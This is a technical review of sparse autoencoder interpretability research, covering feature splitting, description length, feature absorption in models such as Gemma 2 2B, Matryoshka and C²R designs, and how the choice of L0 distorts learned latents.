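Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for shared components directly. They took an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on GPT-2 small, and trained a second SAE with 2,304 units to reconstruct each latent's decoder direction from about four of those units. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini only the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

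This is good evidence that latents share components, but it doesn't show that they consist only of shared components. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein. Tightly packed units would also share components, since neighbours in a cluster point in similar directions.

Leask and colleagues also found that wider dictionaries add new information as well as recombining what smaller ones contain. They added latents from a 1,536-latent dictionary to a 768-latent one and measured reconstruction quality each time. Some latents improved it, while others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. By their similarity threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

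### Whether splitting ever stops

Under an L1 penalty, splitting should in theory continue almost without limit. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another one is active, such as "labrador" alongside "dog", so it has to divide dogs into kinds that don't overlap. If a token still activates two latents, adding a new latent that points at that token's activation would reduce the penalty. With enough width, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one latent per data point. This splitting comes from the training objective, so it isn't evidence of how the network stores concepts.

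Experiments on artificial data support the general point. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) followed up Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* and found that SAEs learned composites. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes data built from two features on which 1,000 random latents achieve a lower loss than the best pair of latents. But trained SAEs don't always reach the theoretical optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), 200 SAEs trained on known, nested concepts reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of concepts or merged concepts in the way that theory predicts.

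In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide the best evidence for stable units. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. The widest dictionaries also contained both broad and narrow latents, such as ones for food, potatoes and hash browns.

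They also found that one lost concept came back. As the dictionary grew, its best latent for detecting words starting with "a" got worse, then improved again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones. So the main cause of the splitting was probably too tight a limit on active latents, and width alone would not have produced it.

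Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, largely because they assume different forms of sparsity. An L1 penalty falls whenever activity falls, so fusing two concepts always reduces it. The theory of stable units assumes a fixed number of active latents that is large enough for every concept in the text, so fusing has no benefit. It also excludes any dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because the third direction is a sum of the other two. Real SAEs have no such restriction, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. The experimental results may not carry over to SAEs applied to a language model's activations token by token.

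Too little pressure towards sparsity can also cause spurious splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on small networks whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more but kept rising with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the features disappeared.

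Some concepts may occupy several dimensions, which would make them neither narrow units nor composites of broad ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that splitting happens when an SAE must cover such a concept with single directions. The days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle. If only one latent can be active at a time, reconstructing every point on the circle to within 10% of its radius takes 32 evenly spaced latents, which would look like 32 concepts although the model has one. If two can be active, four latents (left, right, up and down) reconstruct the circle perfectly. The paper proposes applying the sparsity limit to groups of latents, so that a whole group can be active together.

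Testing whether the pieces do different jobs would require changing each one separately and observing how the model's output changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discussed a split in GPT-2 small and found no study that had established distinct roles for its pieces. Until someone runs this test on a given split, a narrow latent is only weak evidence that the model has an equally narrow unit.

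### Measuring the length of an explanation

Whatever the pieces are, someone has to read them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to measure an explanation by the number of bits it takes to send. Imagine sending the code for one token to a friend who already has the dictionary. The message must name each active latent and give its strength. Naming one latent out of M takes log₂ M bits, and if a strength takes B bits, the whole message needs at most about

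L0 × (B + log₂ M)

bits. This is the description length. Lowering L0 shortens the list, but keeping the same reconstruction usually requires a wider dictionary, which makes every name longer.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a lookup table with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent takes 1,999 bits, so the total is 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, though by a smaller margin than they report.

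A smaller example shows how a sparser code can have a longer explanation. Compare a dictionary of 1,000 latents with 10 active and a dictionary of 1,000,000 with 5 active. If only the names matter and their order doesn't, the cost is the logarithm of the number of possible sets:

log₂ C(1,000, 10) ≈ 78 bits

log₂ C(1,000,000, 5) ≈ 93 bits

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The second code has half as many active latents, but its explanation is 15 bits longer. Naming a latent takes about 20 bits in the larger dictionary, compared with 10 in the smaller one, which cancels the benefit of the shorter list. The 15-bit difference arises because ignoring the order saves more bits on a list of ten than on a list of five.

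However, this result depends on leaving out the strengths. At 7 bits per strength, the totals are 78 + 70 = 148 bits and 93 + 35 = 128 bits, so the sparser code is shorter. The two codes are equally long at about 3 bits per strength, which is enough to distinguish eight levels. The smaller dictionary is better for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, but someone who needs precise strengths may prefer the larger one.

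The friend in this story has also memorized the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues can neglect the information needed to send it, because it is sent only once for a large dataset. A human reader can't neglect the dictionary's size so easily. At ten seconds per description, reading 1,000 descriptions takes less than three hours, and reading a million takes about 2,800 hours.

### When a composite earns its place

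Description length also gives a rule for when to add a composite latent. Suppose two concepts each occur on 10% of tokens. With short codes for common outcomes, reporting whether each is present takes 0.94 bits per token on average. Suppose a third latent then fires when both concepts occur, and the original two fire only when their concept occurs alone. If the concepts are independent, they coincide on 1% of tokens, and L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19 but the description grows to 0.95 bits. If they coincide on 8% of tokens, the description shrinks to 0.69 bits. The composite shortens the description once the concepts coincide on more than about 2.5% of tokens.

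A sparsity penalty would always favor a composite latent, such as one for "blue square", because it lowers L0 whenever the two concepts occur together, however rarely. Minimizing description length favors the composite only if blue squares are common enough.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of different widths with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments or blurs. An SAE between the two gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Most people would also call strokes a good explanation of a digit, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for language.

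The method can only compare dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction, because leaving information out shortens the description. A dictionary that never fires has a description length of zero. So the person choosing has to train several SAEs to the same error before comparing them, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The GPT-2 comparison above doesn't fully meet this condition, since the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the two alternatives lose nothing. Description length also doesn't measure whether a person can recognise what a latent stands for, so the third base64 latent takes as many bits to name as the one for digits.

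### When splitting does harm

The split between upper-case and lower-case L is harmless. Both latents are easy to recognise, and anyone who wants a "starts with L" detector can combine them into one that fires when either does. Chanin and colleagues point out that either one latent or two may be more useful, depending on the task. Explaining such a group requires a description of each latent and a way to find them all.

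Grouping fails when a reader can't recognise one of the pieces, as could easily have happened with the third base64 latent. Splitting can also remove a broad latent that someone needs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into commas, full stops and question marks. Each piece is readable, but if the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, no single latent represents what matters. In a related problem, feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover.

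Finer division doesn't always make descriptions better either. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 large with a penalty on latents that are easy to rebuild from shared components. The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1, while the reconstruction error grew by 9%. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with a score of 0.73. The new SAE separated "too hot" from "me too", and the two latents scored 0.68 and 0.17. Any English speaker would recognise this distinction, yet one of the new latents was much harder to describe than the original.

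Some SAEs are designed to keep broad latents when narrow ones appear. A Matryoshka SAE has several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next and trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest dictionary can only do this with broad latents, and the larger ones add detail. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this design reduces splitting substantially but still leaves redundant and composite latents.

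One can judge how a trained SAE splits a concept by comparing the F1 of its latents with that of a probe on the full activation. If a few latents with clear descriptions come close to the probe's F1, a person can group them and lose little. If F1 is still far below the probe's after ten or fifteen latents, the concept may be split among many latents, and a wider dictionary would probably divide it further. In that case, a less sparse SAE of the same width is a better option, since the broad latent may return when more latents can be active.

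## Finding the cases a broad latent silently misses

When a broad latent splits completely, a reader can see that it is gone. Sometimes, though, it stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower latent fires on them instead. Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and named it feature absorption. For example, a latent may seem to detect words that start with S, yet never fire on "short". Such a latent can have perfect precision but incomplete recall, and its description doesn't show which cases it misses.

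### Why training rewards the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data, for which they knew the true concepts. They built activations from four concepts whose directions were at right angles, and trained an SAE with four latents. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then let the second concept occur only with the first, still in 5% of inputs, which made the first a parent and the second its child, like "starts with S" and "short". The parent's latent no longer fired on inputs that contained the child.

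Counting active latents shows why. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. If each concept has its own latent, the two latents together add this much to L0:

0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

Now suppose that the child's latent points along both directions at once, and the parent's latent stays inactive whenever the child is present. The two latents then add only

0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25

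The reconstruction is equally perfect, since the child's latent supplies both directions. But the parent's latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, a recall of 80%, and it misses every input that contains the child.

The paper also proves that the L1 penalty rewards every step towards this outcome. Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's, both of length 1, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder vector is u − δv for the parent's latent and v for the child's. The decoder directions are u and v + δu. When both concepts are present, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

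(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This is exact for every δ, as is the reconstruction when the parent occurs alone. The average L1 penalty is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

which is lowest at full absorption.

The proof allows the child's latent a longer decoder direction than the parent's. In practice, an L1 penalty is only meaningful if all directions have the same length, because a latent with a longer direction can produce the same output with a smaller value. If every direction has length 1, the child's latent needs a value of √2 at full absorption. Absorption still lowers the penalty, from 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, but this is a smaller reduction than with the longer direction.

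Less tidy data gave a milder result, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, its latent often still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire at all. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the value of the parent's latent fell only to 0.67.

Partial absorption reduces an L1 penalty but not the number of active latents, so absorption helps a TopK SAE only when it turns the parent's latent off completely, which frees a place for another latent. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial concepts, so replacing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent it.

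Under enough pressure, the children can disappear instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this different outcome, in which apple, banana and pear all share one latent for fruit. Suppose that k children are present at once, that each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children cost λk. A single shared latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

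λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three children and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings tested. With only one child present, there is no finite threshold, so a shared latent is never beneficial. This is the case in the toy model, where the parent's latent goes silent.

### The missing word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few examples and then asked it for the first letters of words. They recorded the activation at each word and trained a probe for each letter. For each probe, they picked the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction.

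In a layer 3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent clearly stood out for the letter S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which fires on variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

An ablation experiment showed that the model was getting the letter from this other latent. The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the answer S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. The "short" latent had an effect above 6, while no other latent reached 0.5. When they removed only the part of the "short" latent that lay along the probe's direction for S, setting the latent to zero no longer made a significant difference.

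Comparing directions alone could easily have missed this. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe (1 would mean the same direction), about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction.

### Measuring how much is missing

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement, the absorption rate, which they compute for each letter:

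1. Find the main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe. This includes all the pieces of a split concept, so a harmless split into "l" and "L" doesn't count as a failure.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Ablate the latents on each of these words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
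4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words where a main latent fires weakly and words where several narrow latents together supply the letter. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

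Another method measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. It needs no ablation and works at every layer. SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests, scores absorption by whether other latents make up for what the main ones miss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of ten words that start with S. If the main latent misses three and other latents make up for all three, the score is 30%. SAEBench scores aren't directly comparable to rates from the ablation method.

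Every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and those they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell.

Two later studies give a rough idea of how much L0 matters. Both tested BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using text from the Pile. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption score of 0.49 at an L0 of 40, while Jin and colleagues report 0.19 at an L0 of 100.

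Bussmann and colleagues also show the effect of dictionary width in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent.

Absorption differs greatly between models. At an L0 of 100, Jin and colleagues measured 0.147 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, so one model's score is little help in predicting another's. Within Gemma 2 2B, absorption was no higher for rare letters than for common ones. Q, J and X all scored below 0.1, and absorption rose slightly, if at all, with a letter's frequency.

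Nearly all this evidence comes from spelling, where anyone can list the right answers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of concepts. Measuring how often absorption affects a concept such as deception is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of cases.

### The best L0 for first letters

Absorption helps explain why first-letter latents have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same trade-off in synthetic data with known concepts, so it isn't limited to spelling.

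F1 is highest between these extremes. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. No SAE matched the probe, even at its best L0.

They warn against treating these ranges as optimal, since the best L0 depends on the letter and the task. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, while others peaked at around 30 to 50. In another experiment, they tried to make the model answer with a different letter by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another letter's. This worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150.

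F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a latent makes. The S latent's score of 0.81 could come from perfect precision and 68% recall, or from 68% precision and perfect recall. Someone who wants to catch every case should look at recall separately.

### Why examples don't show the gap

Reading more of the S latent's examples won't reveal the gap, because "short" isn't among its firings at any strength.

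The usual test of a description is hardly better. Suppose a judge has a description of the parent in the toy model and sees 50 inputs on which the parent's latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't. All of the first 50 contain the parent. The latent is inactive on 80% of all inputs. These include the inputs with the child (5% of the total), so about 1 in 16 inactive inputs contains the parent, or roughly three of the judge's 50. The judge gets only those three wrong, so the description scores 97% even though the latent misses a fifth of the parent's cases.

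Real explanation scores are just as uninformative. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had the same average explanation score, 0.931, but their absorption scores were 0.191 and 0.036 respectively.

The misses are also systematic, which makes them worse than the same number of random misses. A latent that misses 5% of cases at random will almost certainly activate on a text that mentions the concept ten times. But if the missed 5% are all uses of one word, the latent will never activate on a text that refers to the concept only by that word, however often it appears.

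Finding such a gap means starting from the concept instead of the latent. Someone has to collect cases where the concept is present, using labels, a word list or a probe, and check whether the latent fires on each. If an absorbed word makes up a share s of the cases, a random sample of n cases includes it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For the child in the toy model, s is 20%, so sampling 14 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. For a word that makes up 1% of the cases, the same chance requires about 300 samples. Where a word list exists, testing each word once is more efficient than sampling.

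The next step is to see what the missed cases have in common. If the latent fails on every use of one word, and another latent fires there and supplies the concept's direction, absorption is the likely cause. Chanin and colleagues also suggest a way to search without labels. In the toy model, the parent's encoder vector points partly away from the child, but its decoder direction doesn't. A mismatch between the two therefore suggests absorption, though other things may cause one too.

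Anyone who finds the absorbing latents can add them to the detector, so that it fires when either the "starts with S" latent or the "short" latent is active. But many words may each have an absorbing latent, so a complete detector could need many latents besides the one whose description looked right.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested attempt to prevent absorption during training. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the nested dictionaries:

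L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ uses those in the next, and x̂ₙ uses them all. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the toy model's parent latent but not the child latent. When both concepts are present, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The parent latent's silence now increases the loss, even if the full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly.

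Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 latents and the largest with 65,536. At an L0 of 40, its absorption was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also had a latent for female words, which fired on both names.

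The direct drawbacks were modest. The share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into the model, it predicted text about as well as it did with BatchTopK's reconstructions, at least at larger L0.

The number of dictionaries and their weights determine how much reconstruction is sacrificed to reduce absorption. Using three dictionaries instead of five improved the model's predictions but increased absorption. Giving more weight to the larger dictionaries had the same effect. Using ten dictionaries reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions and explanation scores much worse.

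The smallest dictionaries have too few latents for all the concepts, which causes a less visible problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child that occurred as often as in the earlier toy model. The latent pointed mostly along the parent's direction, but also about a quarter as much along the child's.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. A latent that points only along the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.05, because it omits the child in 5% of inputs. Tilting it toward the child, so that its child component is 0.24 times its parent component, reduces the error to 0.038. The mixing here is caused by a dictionary that is too narrow, though a low L0 can also cause mixing. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixing was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, including the smallest one Bussmann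 and colleagues used.

Absorption pushes the parent's encoder vector away from the child, and mixing pushes it towards the child. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the smaller dictionaries less weight, so that the two errors partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made them cancel almost exactly.

On Gemma 2 2B, several scores were best, and absorption remained low, when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. With five dictionaries, the smallest then has 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 times the weight of the full one. But a single set of weights can't suit every parent-child pair, and according to the paper, both faults will probably remain to some extent.

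Matryoshka SAEs also did especially well on two SAEBench tests of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, but this evidence is weaker than it first seemed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores can get worse as an SAE is trained for longer, and recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. The audit didn't examine the absorption score, so the main result stands.

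Low absorption also doesn't guarantee that the latents point in the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four types of SAE on synthetic data. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between the true directions and their closest latents was 0.375 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.825 for TopK. Matryoshka latents also activate less reliably on reworded text as the dictionary widens.

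Martin-Linares and Ling tried to improve the design by keeping the latents that matter most. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they selected the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's predictions. They fixed the encoder vectors of these latents, retrained everything else and repeated the process seven times. The 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds became the core. SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their explanation scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0.

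### Penalising overlap across a batch

C²R, from Jin and colleagues, keeps a single dictionary and adds a penalty. Ordinary sparsity penalties apply to each token separately, where one active latent always incurs a smaller penalty than two. C²R instead takes each latent's values across a whole batch, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root.

In the toy model, suppose a batch has 20 inputs with the parent concept alone, 5 with both concepts and 75 with neither, and all decoder directions have length 1.

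| Penalty on the batch | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 = 27.1 |
| Square root of summed squares | √25 + √5 = 7.24 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, while the new penalty is lower with separate latents.

C²R applies this penalty only between each latent and the one whose decoder direction is most similar, because penalizing every pair would also merge unrelated concepts. It multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions. In the toy model, separate latents have decoder directions at right angles, so their penalty is zero. With full absorption, the squared similarity is 0.5.

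The multiplier does much of the work, because the square-root term alone doesn't favour zero absorption. In the toy model, it is lowest, at 7.07, when δ is one third. Jin and colleagues show that this term discourages absorption only when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the sum of the parent's squared values on inputs without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared values. Here A is 20 and B is 5, which gives one third. In their trained SAEs, the median of A/B was about 82, so the limit for a typical pair was about 10%. The condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. Their theoretical guarantee therefore has exceptions, mostly where absorption was already slight.

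The table compares C²R with other methods at an L0 of 100 on Gemma 2 2B, with each SAE trained five times. One of these methods, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Absorption | Reduction from BatchTopK | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
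| BatchTopK | 0.191 | – | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 57% | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 66% | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 81% | 0.960 |

C²R reduced absorption by two thirds without worsening reconstruction. Jin and colleagues say it had the least absorption, but in their results Matryoshka SAEs did better. C²R beat Matryoshka SAEs only on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK had less than 1% absorption. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

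C²R and Matryoshka SAEs differ in reconstruction by only 0.003. That difference seems worth accepting for roughly half the absorption if someone mainly wants broad latents without gaps. C²R may suit someone who needs latents that overlap less, since its average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for Matryoshka SAEs.

Doubling the penalty reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in one test but worsened reconstruction. C²R also left 0.9% of latents dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are similar.

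### What the repairs leave behind

Another approach is to change the patterns that cause absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts how words occur together during training. This consistently reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

None of these methods removes the problem. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but still scored 3.6% at an L0 of 100 and 5% at an L0 of 40. These are averages over all the letters and words in the test, and a latent with a low average can still miss a particular word every time. Someone who needs high recall should therefore test even a Matryoshka latent on labelled cases, including the narrow kinds of case most likely to have their own latents.

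## Setting how many latents are active at once

Absorption gets worse as L0 falls, which is one reason to let more latents fire on each token. A low L0 also changes the directions that the latents represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, whereas most papers treat it as a free choice between a shorter code and a better reconstruction. They argue that when L0 is below that value, nearly every latent in the dictionary starts to point partly along concepts that belong to other latents.

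### Two concepts and one active latent

Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. Each occurs alone on 40% of inputs, and they occur together on the other 20%. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active per input.

If each latent points exactly along one concept, the SAE reconstructs the single-concept inputs perfectly. When both concepts are present, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is

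0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

Now tilt each latent towards the other concept by an angle θ. A concept that occurs alone no longer lies exactly along its latent, which leaves an error of sin²θ. But when both concepts are present, the active latent supplies some of each, and the error falls to 1 − sin 2θ. The average becomes

0.80 sin²θ + 0.20 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest at about 13 degrees, where it equals 0.042 + 0.111 = 0.153. Training that minimises the error therefore moves away from the pure latents. Tilting only one latent, by 22.5 degrees, reduces the error further, to 0.117, because that latent can handle every input with both concepts while the other stays pure.

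Even a 1-degree tilt lowers the error overall. It adds 0.0002 to the error on single-concept inputs but removes 0.007 from the error on the others, because the increase grows with the square of the angle while the reduction is proportional to the angle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for TopK SAEs. If some inputs contain more active concepts than the SAE has active latents, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so an SAE that starts with that dictionary moves away from it during training. The proof assumes that the encoder and decoder use the same directions and that neither adds a constant.

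Mixing can also lead a reader to misdescribe a latent. In the example, a latent tilted by 13 degrees has a value of 0.97 when its concept occurs alone and 1.20 when both concepts occur. Its strongest examples therefore all contain both concepts, and a reader who studies only those may describe the pair instead of the single concept.

### Negative mixing

Real SAEs do add constants, and this affects which concepts mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five artificial concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first concept was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five concepts. They then started from the correct dictionary and trained with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because it fixes only the average number of active latents. The latents for the other four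 concepts each took on part of the first. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the concepts.

The latents for the other concepts took on a negative amount of the first concept when it tended not to occur with them, and none of it when there was no correlation. The proof predicts neither result, because without constants any co-occurrence favors including a positive amount of the first concept.

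An experiment in *Feature Hedging* suggests an explanation. Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE one latent for two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned the first, and the decoder's constant learned the second at a strength of 0.2, matching its frequency. In another run, the second concept occurred on 20% of inputs without the first but only 10% of inputs with it. A constant of 0.2 is then 0.1 too large when the first concept is present, and the latent can subtract the excess. The trained latent did include a negative amount of the second concept.

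Most pairs of topics rarely occur together in ordinary text, so negative mixing could be common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction. Reading passages about French poetry would never reveal the mixing. But strengthening the latent to change the model's output would also subtract the Harry Potter direction, and the negative of a concept's direction may have no meaning in the model. They suspect this partly explains why editing latents often gives disappointing results.

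### How mixing differs from absorption

Feature hedging, Chanin and colleagues' name for the mixing in narrow dictionaries, is closely related, since in both cases the SAE has too few resources for the concepts in its input. Mixing is easy to confuse with absorption because both leave latents with parts of several concepts.

| | Absorption | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error, when latents or active places are too few |
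| Concepts affected | A parent and its child | Any correlated concepts |
| Effect on the parent's latent | Encoder changes, decoder doesn't | Encoder and decoder change together |
| Widening the dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |
| Lowering L0 | Makes it worse | Makes it worse |

Changing the width therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other, while raising an L0 that is too low should reduce both. In a reply to readers of the post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, its author makes this argument and expects that moving L0 towards its correct value will not worsen absorption.

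Evidence from language models is less clear. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old one, so they measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. For BatchTopK, they found more mixing at very low L0, but the effect was minor compared with the effect of width. The test only detects mixing that involves concepts that receive a new latent, so it could miss mixing between concepts that already have latents, which is the damage that a low L0 causes in the toy models.

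Some forms of sparsity pressure can prevent a latent from mixing concepts. In a toy SAE with one latent and two positively correlated concepts, a strong L1 penalty kept the latent aligned with a single concept, because mixing in the other would have made it fire on more inputs and increased the penalty.

### A toy model with eleven active concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a toy model with 50 randomly correlated concepts in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 concepts were active at once, a number they call the true L0. Their SAEs had 50 latents, enough for each concept to have its own.

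The SAE learned every concept with an L0 of 11, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed, and the latents for common concepts were the worst affected. On 100,000 inputs, the incorrect dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary limited to the same L0.

An L0 of 18 caused damage too, but many latents were still correct. When more latents may fire than an input needs, they can often reconstruct it in several ways, so training need not find the right one. For two directions u and w, for example, latents pointing along u + w and u − w can reconstruct u perfectly if both may fire. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a run that gradually lowered L0 from 10 to 2 on a smaller toy model whose true L0 was 5. The latents for rare concepts were worse affected while L0 was above 5, and the latents for common concepts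 went wrong first once it fell below 5.

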